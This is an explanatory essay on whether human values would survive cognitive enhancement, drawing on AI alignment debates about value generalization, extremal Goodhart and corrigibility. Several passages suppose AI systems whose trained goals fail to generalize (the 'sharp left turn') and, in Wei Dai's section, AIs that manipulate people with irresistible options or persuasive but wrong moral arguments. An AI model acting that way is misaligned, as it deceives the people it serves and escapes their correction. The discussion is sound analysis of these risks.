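# Whether human values hold up under much greater capability and unfamiliar options

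## The question and the enhancement plans that raise it

Cognitive enhancement is any method that makes a person, or a future person, much better at solving problems by thinking. Giving a child hundreds of extra genetic variants for high intelligence would probably qualify, but drinking coffee does not. A small group of researchers and funders wants such children to be born, mainly because they believe that nobody alive is clever enough to make smarter-than-human artificial intelligence safe, and that cleverer people might be.

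The enhancement plan helps only if the smarter humans still want roughly what decent people want today. Nobody has tested this directly, because no such humans exist, but researchers can study people with smaller changes or advantages, such as sudden wealth, rare talent or an electrode implanted in the brain.

### What the proposers want to do

The best-known version of the plan comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a halt to frontier AI development, and a page of its online supplement, *Why would making humans smarter help?*, discusses what people might do with the time. They think alignment, the problem of building an AI whose goals are safe for people, is solvable in principle but far beyond today's researchers, who cannot reliably tell a real solution from one that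 merely feels right. Alchemists had the same trouble when they tried to make gold. Einstein is the counterexample, because he reached general relativity by thinking hard about scant evidence, decades before satellite clocks made its effects plain. People "one or two steps" beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might catch themselves rationalizing, and might stop expecting clever ideas to work when they don't.

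Yudkowsky and Soares give reasons to trust enhanced humans. They write that humans come "pre-aligned" in a way that AIs do not. In their view, the smartest humans share the basic prosocial motives of everyone else, and enhanced humans would keep essentially the same brain architecture and emotions. A companion page, *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, adds that people have some chance of telling kind people from somewhat sociopathic ones. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore deny that enhanced humans pose a major "human alignment" problem, but they grant a weaker one, because members of any group may pursue their own ends, and a group in charge of building superintelligence might try to seize power.

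They expect that weaker problem to be tractable if the people start out visibly altruistic, their intelligence rises slowly and only modestly, and they work in a well-designed institution with well-designed incentives. The plan also depends on the halt to AI, because the enhanced researchers would need years or decades. The page also says that they would not have to hold their minds together while growing into something millions of times larger. This claim is much narrower than "human values survive any amount of intelligence", so refuting the broad claim would not by itself refute Yudkowsky and Soares.

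Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a mathematician, worked at MIRI for seven years and concluded that neither he nor anyone else was smart enough to solve the problem, according to Mother Jones' *Creating baby geniuses to thwart the AI threat?* (2026). In late 2024 he founded the Berkeley Genomics Project to make the case for editing the genes of human embryos. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), he sets the goal of creating many people whose cognitive ability is 7 standard deviations (SD) above the mean. A standard deviation measures spread in a population and equals 15 points on the usual IQ scales, so 7 SD would correspond to an IQ of 205, although the scale isn't meaningful that high. About one person in 10^12 reaches that level by chance, so the expected number among the roughly eight billion people alive is about 0.01, compared with about eight at 6 SD. Benson-Tilsen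 stops at 7 SD because changing the process that creates humans has many possible downsides, and going further would add unnecessary risk.

Writers have different amounts of enhancement in mind, which accounts for some of the disagreement. Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026) counts a gain of 30 or 50 IQ points as "strong". (HIA is human intelligence amplification, and X-risk is the risk of human extinction or something comparable.) *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025), a sceptical essay, considers IQs in the 300s, more than 13 SD above the mean. It roughly estimates that a trillion dollars a year, at $100,000 a child, would produce ten million such people annually. Conclusions about a few dozen researchers somewhat beyond von Neumann may not apply to them.

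### The methods, and which of them puts values most at risk

Benson-Tilsen's preferred method is germline engineering, which means making a baby from a cell whose genome carries many variants that raise IQ. He estimates the gain using a polygenic score, a sum over many genetic variants that predicts a trait. Existing scores explain a little over 12 percent of the variation in IQ, so they correlate with it at about √0.12, or 0.35, which he rounds down to one third. A genome 10 SD up on the score should then give an expected gain of more than 3.3 SD, about 50 IQ points. By the same conversion, a gain of 7 SD in IQ from an average starting point would take 21 SD on the score, unless geneticists find a better score. These estimates assume that the variants' effects keep adding up far beyond the range anyone has observed, an assumption that *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than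 AI Alignment* treats with caution.

The main bottleneck is that nobody yet knows how to give an engineered cell the right epigenomic state, meaning the chemical marks that control which genes are active. Without it, the cell can't grow into a healthy child.

The prospects for adults look weaker. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic estimate is that editing genes in the adult brain could add at most 2 or 3 standard deviations, because childhood learning windows have closed and many of the relevant genes are no longer active. Linking distant brain areas with electrodes would probably require over a million connections to have much effect. Current implants have fewer than ten thousand, and their electrodes kill more neurons than they record. He also considers transplanting a hundred million or more lab-grown neurons and giving adults signalling molecules that might reopen childlike learning, but he dismisses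 nootropics and brain training.

He expects the most value drift from the remaining method, brain emulation, which simulates a scanned human brain on a computer and adds software improvements. He gives two reasons. First, the structures beneath the cortex carry much of what people value, and they are harder to model accurately because they are more varied than the cortex. Second, engineers would fill in any details they did not understand with whatever makes the simulation run, whereas growing up shapes an ordinary child. The other methods, by contrast, modify a working human brain. His ranking is a judgement based on these considerations, not on measurements, and he says the numbers in his summary table are made up.

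People have started to act on some of these plans. Truthdig's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes a meeting of about 100 people that Benson-Tilsen's organisation convened in Berkeley in June 2025. It also describes three start-ups, Bootstrap Bio, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, that were considering embryo editing for use in pregnancies. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after its founders quarrelled.

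Germline engineering fits badly with the conditions that Yudkowsky and Soares set, because an embryo cannot start out visibly altruistic. An institution could pick the kindest of the children once they had grown up, but the other enhanced children would exist by then too. Benson-Tilsen also does not want to restrict the technology to good people. *HIA and X-risk part 2* assumes open access because restriction looks largely infeasible and ethically fraught.

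### Values, and what it means for them to generalize

A value is something a person cares about for its own sake and would endorse on reflection, unlike a passing want. A mother's concern for her daughter's happiness is a value, but her wish for a third glass of wine is not if she would disown it the next morning. Reflection is deliberate reasoning about what one values, including checking intuitions and principles against each other. For example, a man who dotes on his dog but eats bacon might notice that these conflict and work out which to change. A person may also have second-order desires, which are desires about their own desires, as when a smoker wants a cigarette but wants not to want it.

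Values generalize when they keep guiding choices in new situations in ways the person would endorse. If a girl learns not to lie to her parents and twenty years later files an honest tax return that no one will check, her honesty has generalized. The tax return is a mild case of what machine learning researchers call distribution shift, a change from the range of situations that shaped a mind to a different range in which it must act. Moving from a village where you know everyone in need to a city full of strangers is a more severe case. Researchers call anything outside the original range "out of distribution".

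A person's option set is everything they can choose. It grows with money, skill, technology or power. For example, passing a driving test gives a seventeen-year-old more options without immediately changing her character.

Value drift is a change in a person's values that the person did not choose and would not have endorsed beforehand. A lawyer who entered the profession to defend tenants and now cares mainly about making partner has drifted if the lawyer's younger self would have been appalled. People tend to approve of the values they have ended up with, so asking them afterwards settles little. The test has to be whether a person's values would stay good by the standards that person holds now. An embryo has no standards yet, so an engineered child's values have to be judged by somebody else's, presumably those of the parents or of people now alive.

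### Four changes under one name

"Greater capability" covers several changes that can come separately. Evidence about one of them may be nearly worthless for another.

| Change | Familiar case | Where the plans would bring it about | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same person has more options | A lottery win | Any method, once enhanced people gain money, influence or new technology | Studies of lottery winners; the history of societies that grew rich and powerful; surveys about the experience machine, an imaginary device that supplies any experience a person likes |
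| A person has more ability | A mathematical prodigy | Any method that works | Studies that follow gifted people over decades |
| A person's brain has changed physically | A patient with a brain implant | Adult gene editing, electrodes, transplanted neurons, emulation | Clinical cases after stimulation or surgery; neuroscience of the innate drives, such as hunger and fear |
| A person can edit their own motives | A smoker who takes a drug that dulls the craving | Emulation above all | What people do with the tools for this that already exist |

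The fit is loose in every row of the table. Lottery winners gain money but their brains stay the same, so lotteries are a fairly clean test of new options and don't test anything else. Prodigies were always gifted, so their lives can't show what a sudden jump in ability would do, and by the arithmetic above, no study is likely to include anyone at 7 SD. Neurosurgical patients were already ill, and their doctors were trying to relieve a tremor or depression, not raise intelligence. People who want to edit their motives today can blunt an appetite, but they can't give themselves a chosen new interest, such as a love of topology. Experiments on AI systems don't fit in any row, because they test what happens to the goals a learning system picked up in training when its situation changes, and they bear on people only by analogy.

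"More ability" also needs a definition. *HIA and X-risk part 2* counts wisdom, judgement and even empathy as forms of intelligence but leaves out kindness, conscientiousness and emotional regulation. It acknowledges that in practice intelligence will mean IQ, because IQ is easy to measure. IQ is then a proxy for what people actually want. Benson-Tilsen illustrates the danger with a three-year-old who gains an adult's strength but not an adult's self-control. The result would be a disaster, whereas a child who gained both would do little damage. He includes this in a list of arguments against his own programme, though he does not wholly believe the list.

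### Three ways for values to fail

A person's values sometimes don't determine what they should do. Before hospitals had ventilators, no family needed a view on when to switch one off, and many families who first faced the choice found that their beliefs didn't settle it. A person who could run a thousand copies of their own mind would face such questions daily.

In other cases a person's values clearly favor a choice that the person comes to regret. Suppose a man's loyalty to his friends serves him well for forty years. He then becomes a minister, appoints his friends out of loyalty, and later sees that he has corrupted his department. His values have not changed, but once he had the power to make appointments, acting on them had bad results by his own standards.

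The values themselves can also change, as the lawyer's did. This failure is the hardest to detect, because the lawyer may be perfectly content, whereas the family knows it is at a loss and the minister eventually feels that something is wrong. A study that asks people whether they are satisfied with their choices can detect regret, but it will miss a change in values unless someone recorded what the same people cared about earlier.

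Some of the conditions that Yudkowsky and Soares attach to their plan guard against these failures better than others. Visible altruism at the start is evidence of a person's current values, but only weak evidence of what they will value later. Slow, modest enhancement is a stronger safeguard because it keeps each shift small and gives colleagues time to notice a change. Good institutions can restrain people whatever they come to want, but only while the enhanced members cannot outwit whoever runs the institution.

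On the pessimistic view, human values formed within a narrow range of situations and powers, and we have no good reason to expect them to guide people well far outside that range. *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* goes further, arguing that power tends to corrupt individual humans and that their minds are harder to inspect and correct than an AI's.

Optimists think enhanced people would keep the body, emotions and innate drives that human values grow from, and could use their added ability to find and fix mistakes in what they want. Benson-Tilsen argues in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) that values depend on understanding, so people who understand more are better able to value well.

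## Why values shaped at human scale might fail beyond it

### Sweeteners, contraception and whose goal failed

Pessimists usually begin with evolution. Natural selection favoured drives that tended to leave more surviving descendants in the conditions our ancestors lived in. A taste for sweetness led them to ripe fruit and its calories, and a desire for sex led to children. According to the anthropology magazine Sapiens, most other vertebrates also carry the two genes that encode the sweet receptor, which go back hundreds of millions of years. People later invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy, and reliable contraception, which lets them have sex without having children. Sweetness had been a proxy for calories that worked only while sweet things were nourishing.

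Evolution has no goals, but suppose its goal was reproductive success. That goal failed to carry over into the modern world, but people kept wanting what they had always wanted. A couple who use contraception for twenty years and never have children may have exactly the life they hoped for. In *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, Dynomight presents the usual argument that evolution failed, but adds that the failure is probably good for us, because a world where everyone tried to maximize their number of descendants sounds grim.

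Junk food is a better example for the pessimist. Lawfare reports that Yudkowsky and Soares use it in their book, citing people's craving for ice cream and Doritos. A man who finishes a bag of Doritos and regrets it has failed by his own standards, since he cares about his health as well as about salt and fat. But his craving didn't change either, and it conflicts with his health because a new product gave him a new way to satisfy it.

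Some writers deny that evolution failed. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that human intelligence was an enormous success by evolution's measure, and that if intelligent species often stopped pursuing reproduction, we should expect to find the ruins of intelligent dinosaurs that suddenly died out. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* objects that selection never had a fixed target, whereas an engineer training a system to classify pictures always rewards correct classification. A reply to *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* argues that although humans have survived well, selection did not produce minds that robustly pursue fitness. These disputes matter more for predicting AI from evolution than they do here, because none of them shows that people lost the wants they had.

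### The premise the pessimist needs

To get from evolution's failure to a warning about human values, the pessimist has to add a premise, roughly that knowing the conditions that shaped a mind does little to help you predict what it will want, or what its wants will lead to, once it has far greater powers and options. Yudkowsky and Soares hold a version of this premise about AI. As the economist Robin Hanson (2025) paraphrases their reasoning in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, nobody can predict what a trained AI will want long after its training, just as someone who knew only that natural selection had produced humans would have found it very hard to predict a liking for ice cream or sucralose. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* quotes a related claim from Soares's earlier essay on what he calls the sharp left turn, in which an AI's capabilities leap forward and its alignment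 turns out to be shallow and fails to generalize.

Hanson's main objection is that if the premise holds for minds in general, it holds for humans too. He says the argument would condemn any descendants who change through selection or training, whether or not they are machines. He suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares regard changes in human descendants as minor because they think culture matters little compared with DNA. That would fit their trust in enhanced people, who would keep the ordinary human brain architecture. But the ice cream example counts against that trust. Modern people have much the same brains as their ancestors, yet the old cravings lead them to things nobody in the ancestral world could have predicted. People who keep that architecture may still want the same things, but wanting them may no longer lead to good results.

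The premise may also be too strong. In a comment on Hanson's essay, Falk Lieder argues that the ice cream case was predictable. An animal needs a way to detect when it has achieved a useful subgoal, such as eating calories, and a simple detector checks only a few features, so anything new with those features will set it off. If that is right, researchers could work out which future inventions would exploit each human drive. Erich Grunewald replies that this won't explain poetry, chess, monasticism or philosophy. He seems right, but most people are glad to have poetry, so a want can be unpredictable without being bad.

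Quintin Pope rejects the comparison itself. In machine learning, a system fails to generalize when engineers train it in one environment and it then behaves badly in another. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, points out that this didn't happen to humans, because people raised in the Pleistocene never faced modern conditions. Each modern child learns what to want afresh, from rewards and prediction errors, in a world that already contains ice cream. Pope therefore counts ancestral and modern people as separate "training runs".

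Quintin Pope thinks learning within a lifetime shapes human minds more than natural selection does. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a twenty-year generation, while natural selection takes a single step. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns passes into lasting culture, culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. Pope uses this to explain why human abilities grew so quickly once people could hand knowledge down, and he concludes that forecasters should stop citing evolution when they predict AI development. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* calls that quite a leap, because the same standard would rule out almost every argument from past cases. This is a fair objection to Pope's conclusion, but it doesn't refute his point about separate training runs.

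Pope was writing about AI, but his distinction also separates two kinds of human enhancement. An adult with a surgically improved brain has already formed her values, so she would be a trained mind in a new situation. An engineered embryo would be a new training run, because the child would learn what to want while already having unusual abilities. The child might still grow up with values that horrify its parents, but we can infer very little about how likely that is from the history of sweeteners.

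Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, discuss arguments that natural selection shaped at least some human values in a way that discredits them. For instance, if we favour our own children only because ancestors who did so left more descendants, a philosopher might say that origin gives us no reason to think the favouritism is right. Such arguments cast doubt on values even in ordinary life, but they could also affect how values generalize, because an unusually able reasoner might find them convincing and discard commitments that most people now would hate to lose.

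### Wei Dai's argument from machine learning

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI safety for many years, raised a similar worry in 2018, starting from known defects of machine-learned systems rather than from sweeteners. These systems often fail under distribution shift and are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately constructed to make a system go wrong, such as a photograph with alterations too faint for a person to notice. Dai saw humans as partly a collection of similar learning modules, "designed" with little foresight, and he could find no reason why human value judgements should escape these defects.

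Dai was mainly thinking about what well-meaning AIs might do to people. They could give people so much power so quickly that moral development couldn't keep up, and people's values might no longer apply or might lead to more or less random judgments. They could offer options that some part of a person's motivation can't resist, like much stronger versions of today's video games. They could produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. An AI that sincerely tried to find out what a person most wants might in effect be searching for adversarial examples. Dai noted that new technology would cause some of these problems even without AI. A brilliant inventor trying to find out what she most wants could presumably end up doing the same search on herself.

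Dai also came to think that humans probably behave sensibly only in a small, hard-to-define region of possible situations, with bad behaviour all around it. Most people would accept a weaker claim, that human judgement has something like software bugs, which show up in rare cases. *Human safety problem*, a wiki page on the subject, quotes a similar description, which likens a human to a badly designed AI that has passed safety tests only for "a very narrow distribution of inputs".

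If the bugs are rare, a careful person can mostly avoid them during enhancement, but if the sensible region is small, almost any large change in powers or options leaves it. Dai didn't measure the region, and an analogy can't establish its size. One critic asked what the analogy added to the fact that people behave badly in some situations. Another participant expected quick intuitions to go badly wrong in new environments but wasn't sure that explicit reasoning would. Dai answered that explicit reasoning probably has its own adversarial examples, in the form of persuasive bad arguments. The participant agreed on balance but found the case of explicit reasoning less clear, because human reasoning of this kind has worked well far outside the ancestral environment, whereas machine-learned systems can fail on inputs very close to the ones they learned from.

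In the thread's most probing objection, a commenter asked how a value system could be misaligned with itself. An image classifier that labels a cat a truck is wrong because the animal is a cat, but he said a person's values are presumably the standard that everyone else is trying to match. If he had to compare two utterly alien situations, he expected to feel indifferent rather than to rank them at random. Someone might later persuade him to prefer one, but he thought that would change his beliefs about the situations, not his values.

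Dai admitted that he didn't know how to treat the problem formally, but he suggested that people's values apply to their mental models of the world rather than to the world directly. When a situation is too strange, the model breaks down and the values have nothing to apply to. Milder failures already happen. His example was ineffective charities, many of which may succeed by fooling whatever part of the brain judges how much good a donation does. Their donors still want to help and would be dismayed to learn where their money went.

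Dai also thought that some values are more arbitrary than others. A value learned in childhood in familiar situations, or one backed by a deep philosophical argument, seems less arbitrary than one caused by a cosmic ray hitting a neuron. He considered values randomly extrapolated to alien situations closer to the cosmic ray case. Making this judgment requires a way to tell good extrapolations from bad ones, and the only one he could suggest was philosophical reasoning.

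The objection is weaker if values are what a person would endorse on reflection, because one person then has more than one standard. Her choices in the moment, her considered principles, and her views last year about what she hoped to become can conflict. When they do, it makes sense to say that her values have failed by her own standards. But suppose an enhanced woman reflects carefully, finds no conflict, and no longer cares about other people's suffering. Like the contented lawyer, she has no complaint, so only her earlier self or other people could object.

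### When a good proxy turns bad

A value can stop working well at the extremes in more than one way, and only some are dangerous. Scott Alexander's blog post *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (Slate Star Codex, 2018) begins with a harmless case. Although grip strength and arm strength are closely correlated, the person with the strongest arm usually doesn't have the strongest grip. That person is still very strong by both measures.

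The numbers in this example are only illustrative, since nobody has measured anything like this for human values. Let S be the strength of some familiar sign of a good life, and let U be how good the life really is by the person's considered standards, both scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If S and U follow a joint normal distribution, the two-variable version of the bell curve, with a correlation of 0.9, then the expected value of U is 0.9 × S. Expected U is 1.8 at S = 2 and 6.3 at S = 7, so the gap between S and expected U grows from 0.2 to 0.7. Individual cases scatter around the expected value with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.9²), or about 0.44. Somebody who picks the option with the highest S will therefore often miss the best one, but a higher S is still better on average, however high S goes.

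Now suppose that U = S − 0.1S². At S = 1 this gives 0.9, the same as the straight line, and at S = 2 it gives 1.6. Each extra unit of S adds less than the one before, until U peaks at 2.5 when S reaches 5, after which more S lowers U.

| S | Expected U on the straight line, 0.9S | U on the curve, S − 0.1S² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 6.3 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 9.0 | 0 |

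A person who keeps increasing S along the straight line gets a little less than he hoped for. On the curve, he passes the best point without noticing and eventually loses everything he gained.

Experience in the ordinary range is a poor guide to which case you are in. About 95 percent of a normal population lies between S = −2 and S = 2, where the curve looks nearly straight. Over the whole population, S correlates with the curved U at about 0.99, compared with 0.9 in the harmless case, so someone who judged proxies by their correlations would prefer the dangerous one. A statistician could probably detect the bend with about a hundred exact measurements, even if random noise lowered the correlation to 0.9. But nobody can measure how good a life is to a decimal place, and if the curve stayed straight until S = 4 and then turned down, ordinary data would show almost no trace of the bend.

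The curve is an example of what AI safety researchers call extremal Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people aim at it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism*, gives an explanation that he admits is imprecise. A slightly wrong standard may agree with the right one about a limited set of options, but the agreement breaks down over the far larger set that a more powerful search covers. The option that scores highest on the slightly wrong standard is then, on average, no better by the right standard than an option picked at random.

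Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument conclusive, because someone still has to explain when and why the agreement breaks down. He quotes one attempt by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that a system that optimizes for some things and ignores others will often push the ignored ones to extremes. For example, a man who plans his week purely to maximize his income will schedule no sleep. Carlsmith thinks this explanation is far from sufficient. It does show one way the agreement could break down, but the man in the example would notice the problem within days.

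Slate Star Codex applies the idea to ordinary concepts, such as happiness, before turning to morality. Scandinavians rank happiest when researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, but Latin Americans rank highest on positive emotion, Africans rank highest on how meaningful they find their lives, and Australians do very well on lack of depression. A child learns the word "happy" from easy cases, such as a rich man with a loving family and a prisoner in chronic pain, and those cases don't settle which of these measures the word refers to. Two adults could agree on 99.9 percent of questions about happiness and never discover that they had learned slightly different concepts.

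Moral systems also agree on the easy cases. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who follow strict moral rules all approve of giving to charity and disapprove of stealing from the poor. But a utilitarian with unlimited power might fill the universe with creatures in a drugged ecstasy, which a believer would regard as an abomination. Alexander doubts that his metaphor of grip and arm strength fits this case, because a strong grip comes with a fairly strong arm, whereas the outcomes these moral systems favor have nothing in common. He instead compares the systems to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area that share a track from Balboa Park to West Oakland and then head for opposite ends of the map.

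One person's values can conflict in the same way. Alexander suspects that his own morality amounts to following several moral systems at once. That works as long as they agree, but when they diverge, every system's conclusion seems awful to him. In population ethics, for example, a utilitarian can get by without deciding whether adding happy people makes the world better, as long as creating and destroying people is hard. If it became easy, the utilitarian would have to choose between maximizing the number of happy people and preventing births, and might find both repugnant. Greater intelligence would make the choice clearer, but it wouldn't obviously supply the missing preference. Alexander says this is a problem only for people who, like him, think morality depends on our conception of it. Someone who believes in moral facts independent of our attitudes can try to discover them.

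### Other people's extrapolated values

So far, each person's values have been judged by that person's own standard. Carlsmith asks what happens when one person judges another. He starts from Yudkowsky's claim that value is "fragile", meaning that a future without one important part of human values could be almost worthless. Without boredom, for instance, people might replay one perfect experience for ever. Carlsmith cites an objection from Katja Grace, an AI researcher, who notes that a face without a nose doesn't look much like a face, but that programs trained to generate faces almost never leave out the nose. Small errors in learned values might likewise leave the important parts in place.

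If value really is fragile, however, even small differences between humans' values could make one person's ideal future nearly worthless to another. Some of Carlsmith's friends would accept endless repetition of the best experience, or a life of pleasant illusions. By Yudkowsky's standard, their ideal future has almost no value. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. The two groups read the same blogs and think in much the same way, but given unlimited power, the first would fill the universe with bliss and the second would prefer it empty.

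A person's extrapolated values are, roughly, what she would want if she knew far more and had resolved the conflicts among her wants. Soares expects an AI's goals to depend on accidental details of how it resolves its internal conflicts. Carlsmith replies that human minds are messy too, and that how people resolve their conflicts also depends on where they start. Two enhanced sisters could each reflect carefully, be satisfied with the result, and see no drift in their own values, yet regard the other's ideal world as a catastrophe.

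The "atheism" in Carlsmith's title is a lack of trust in any mind but one's own. He argues that this distrust becomes absurd if every small difference matters, because you could then trust only your present self to run the universe. Even your future self would be unsafe, since reading a book or falling in love might permanently change you. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion, and he thinks a great many humans would do much better with such power than an AI that cared only about paperclips.

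He also doubts that having similar brains is enough to solve the problem, and he calls the idea that people would converge on reflection a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* offers some evidence for it. Human brains are very similar, and people have converged a good deal on morality even though they now live far outside the conditions they evolved in. Negotiation can produce compromises, and many selfish preferences concern a person's own life rather than the whole universe, so people can often just leave each other alone. That seems right for those preferences, but it is less reassuring about enhanced people with strong views on how everyone should live.

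Carlsmith's argument is strongest when someone becomes vastly more capable, takes control of everything and then optimizes it without restraint. The modest plan of Yudkowsky and Soares involves nothing like that, and small differences in values need not be disastrous in a few dozen talented researchers who are employed and supervised. As Carlsmith says, people have never all shared the same values. They live together partly because checks and balances and other limits on power stop any one of them from becoming a dictator.

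### Social checks on people nobody can follow

Those limits might not hold very able people. *HIA and X-risk part 2* treats enhanced humans as out of distribution for society, whose ways of keeping people in line developed around ordinary abilities. Benson-Tilsen is thinking mainly of enhanced people who take up dangerous AI research, but the problem is more general. Society persuades people with arguments, which might not impress someone who can find holes in all of them. It surrounds people with peers who understand them, but very able people may have few such peers. It catches lies and overconfidence, which is hard when nobody can follow the reasoning, and it punishes bad behaviour, which requires catching the offender. It also asks for patience, and a brilliant young woman may decide that a badly run world doesn't deserve hers.

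These checks might fail suddenly. Benson-Tilsen compares the contest between researchers and regulators to tax evasion and media piracy, where he expects something like a threshold. The rules more or less hold while the authorities can catch most offenders, but if the offenders become somewhat more capable, they may escape control altogether. A series of small enhancements might therefore look safe for a long time, so slow change is less reassuring.

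A large group of enhanced people could check one another. But Benson-Tilsen worries that an early cohort might become a close community whose members make the same mistakes and stop pointing out each other's flaws. Everyone else might trust them too much. He also suggests that unenhanced people might stop believing they have any say over the future, and that their values might weaken because they no longer saw a way to act on them.

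He offers these as possibilities and has no data on how likely they are. Some checks also depend much less on out-thinking anyone. A laboratory can require two signatures before it releases a sample, and an auditor can count the money without understanding the research it paid for. But persuading someone or detecting their self-deception requires following their thinking. A colleague who can't follow a researcher's proof can still notice that she has stopped sleeping, but can't tell whether her new theory of ethics is a discovery or a mistake.

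## Why reflection might correct the failures

Optimists put a lot of weight on people's ability to question their own judgments. A researcher can criticize her own new theory of ethics even when her colleagues can't follow it. Unlike an image classifier that takes an altered photograph of a cat for a truck, a woman who feels drawn to a strange option can notice that it is strange, sleep on it, write out the reasons for and against, ask her sister, and change her mind.

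People already reflect on choices that no ancestor faced. In the decades after ventilators arrived, doctors, judges and relatives argued over real cases, and legislatures gave legal force to living wills. Many people now know what treatment they would want long before the decision arises. This fits the reply to Wei Dai that explicit reasoning has already worked far from the ancestral environment.

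Dai found it plausible that explicit reasoning eventually reaches correct judgments if people have enough time and can talk things over with friends. But he expected it to go wrong often along the way, and he thought perhaps only a small fraction of people, those especially good at it, would ever succeed. This is mildly encouraging for a plan meant to produce people who are especially good at reasoning.

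Another commenter thought nobody could solve the problem Dai raised if people can never identify the situations in which their values misfire. In the commenter's view, if people can identify them, the problem is harmless because their complete values were sound all along, since a man who is addicted to social media can also see that he is addicted. This argument ignores how long that can take, because he may see it only after four years, when his marriage is over.

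### Reflective equilibrium

Philosophers have a standard account of how people revise their values. A person starts from her considered judgments, the ones she makes when she is calm and informed and has nothing to gain. She looks for principles that explain them. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, she revises whichever she trusts less, and continues until they fit. John Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium. It is provisional because a new case may upset it.

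Joe Carlsmith imagines a man, Giovanni, who believes that it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is fine to buy the suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child, and that the two cases don't differ morally. He can't consistently hold all three beliefs. Giovanni would give up the third. Someone else might give up the second and start donating. Both would then be consistent, so the method removes the conflict without determining which belief to give up.

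Other mistakes are easier to correct. A man who dotes on his new puppy would stop worrying about its happiness if he learned that it was a simple robot with no feelings. A woman who prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York will keep paying to swap tickets, and she will eventually see from her bank balance that something is wrong.

The lawyer's drifted values are harder to correct through reflection. Reflective equilibrium starts from her current judgments, and if her principles drifted along with them, there is no conflict between the two to prompt a correction.

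### Whether roughly good values improve themselves

Drift would matter less if roughly good values tend to get better. A ball that starts anywhere inside a bowl rolls to the bottom, and mathematicians call the set of such starting points a basin of attraction. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, applied this idea to "corrigible" AI, which roughly means AI that helps its overseers correct it. If a corrigible AI has a slightly wrong picture of its overseer's preferences, it will help improve that picture because the overseer would want it to, whereas an AI with a slightly wrong goal of its own will build successors with the same goal.

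A person might work the same way. A father who tries to treat his children fairly but doesn't quite manage it would usually want to know. His concern for fairness gives him a reason to look for his own mistakes.

Dai noticed that Christiano's argument seems to need a similar basin around human values, because the overseer's preferences may be distorted. He was especially concerned about preferences that affect a person's future preferences. Some people have no interest in hearing arguments against their moral beliefs. Some admire moral certainty more than doubt, and many powerful people pick advisers who agree with them. Others are well-meaning but careless about trying exotic experiences or changing themselves.

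One reply was that the basin is probably wide in some directions and very narrow in others. This seems right. A man who is wrong about the ethics of eating meat can still learn better, but if he comes to despise everyone who criticizes him, he loses much of what would have corrected him. The commenter also thought that broad principles of thinking are easier to get right than specific questions of value, and that good principles correct themselves because people can see which ones work in practice. That holds for weather forecasting, where a bad method produces forecasts that turn out wrong, but a bad method of thinking about ethics may produce nothing that its user would recognize as a failure.

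### Gut feeling as a brake on reasoning

Vladimir Slepnev, another participant in these discussions, thinks the optimists are wrong to trust reflection. He considers it unsafe because it can lead anywhere, and he sees low-level instincts as the safety check. For example, a grand theory of society may imply that killing a whole class of people will bring about a golden age, but a gut feeling that killing so many people is wrong stops the theory's believer from acting on it.

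Dai answered that people's gut feelings developed from a very narrow range of cases. He asked Slepnev to imagine playing a game on a very powerful computer and discovering that it has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. Would it be acceptable for him to shut the game down? Does it help to save the game first, even if he never means to reopen it? Does it matter if identical copies are running elsewhere in the galaxy? Leaving the game on isn't a safe default either, because it might use resources that could do more good elsewhere.

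Someone tried to answer with a principle from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who opposes any irreversible destruction of unique knowledge or experience because it deprives everyone else of something irreplaceable. By that principle, it would be acceptable to switch off the game if it were saved first. Dai replied with an example of two isolated computers, each containing one creature. One creature can blow up the other for a small reward, and it loses nothing because it never had access to the other's knowledge. Dai thought that a principle that allows this can't be right, because it ignores what the creatures experience.

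His rejection rests on an intuition about a situation no human has been in. So intuitions apparently give usable answers at least somewhat beyond the situations in which they formed, which slightly supports Slepnev's view. But Dai remained very unsure about most of his own questions, and he conceded that reflection goes wrong fairly often. The only remedy he saw was learning to reflect better.

He later suggested that intuition and explicit reasoning should act as safety checks on each other. When they conflict, people feel confused, and the confusion is a warning. But people can't work out which action is safe just from being confused about their values, so it isn't clear what they should do next.

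A second check also helps much less if it tends to miss the same bad options as the first. Suppose, for illustration, that gut feeling and reasoning each miss one bad option in ten. If the misses are independent, one bad option in a hundred gets past both. If their correlation is 0.5, about one in eighteen does. If they always miss the same options, the second check adds nothing. Similarly, in machine learning, an input that fools one neural network tends to fool others with different designs, so combining several networks mostly doesn't help against such inputs.

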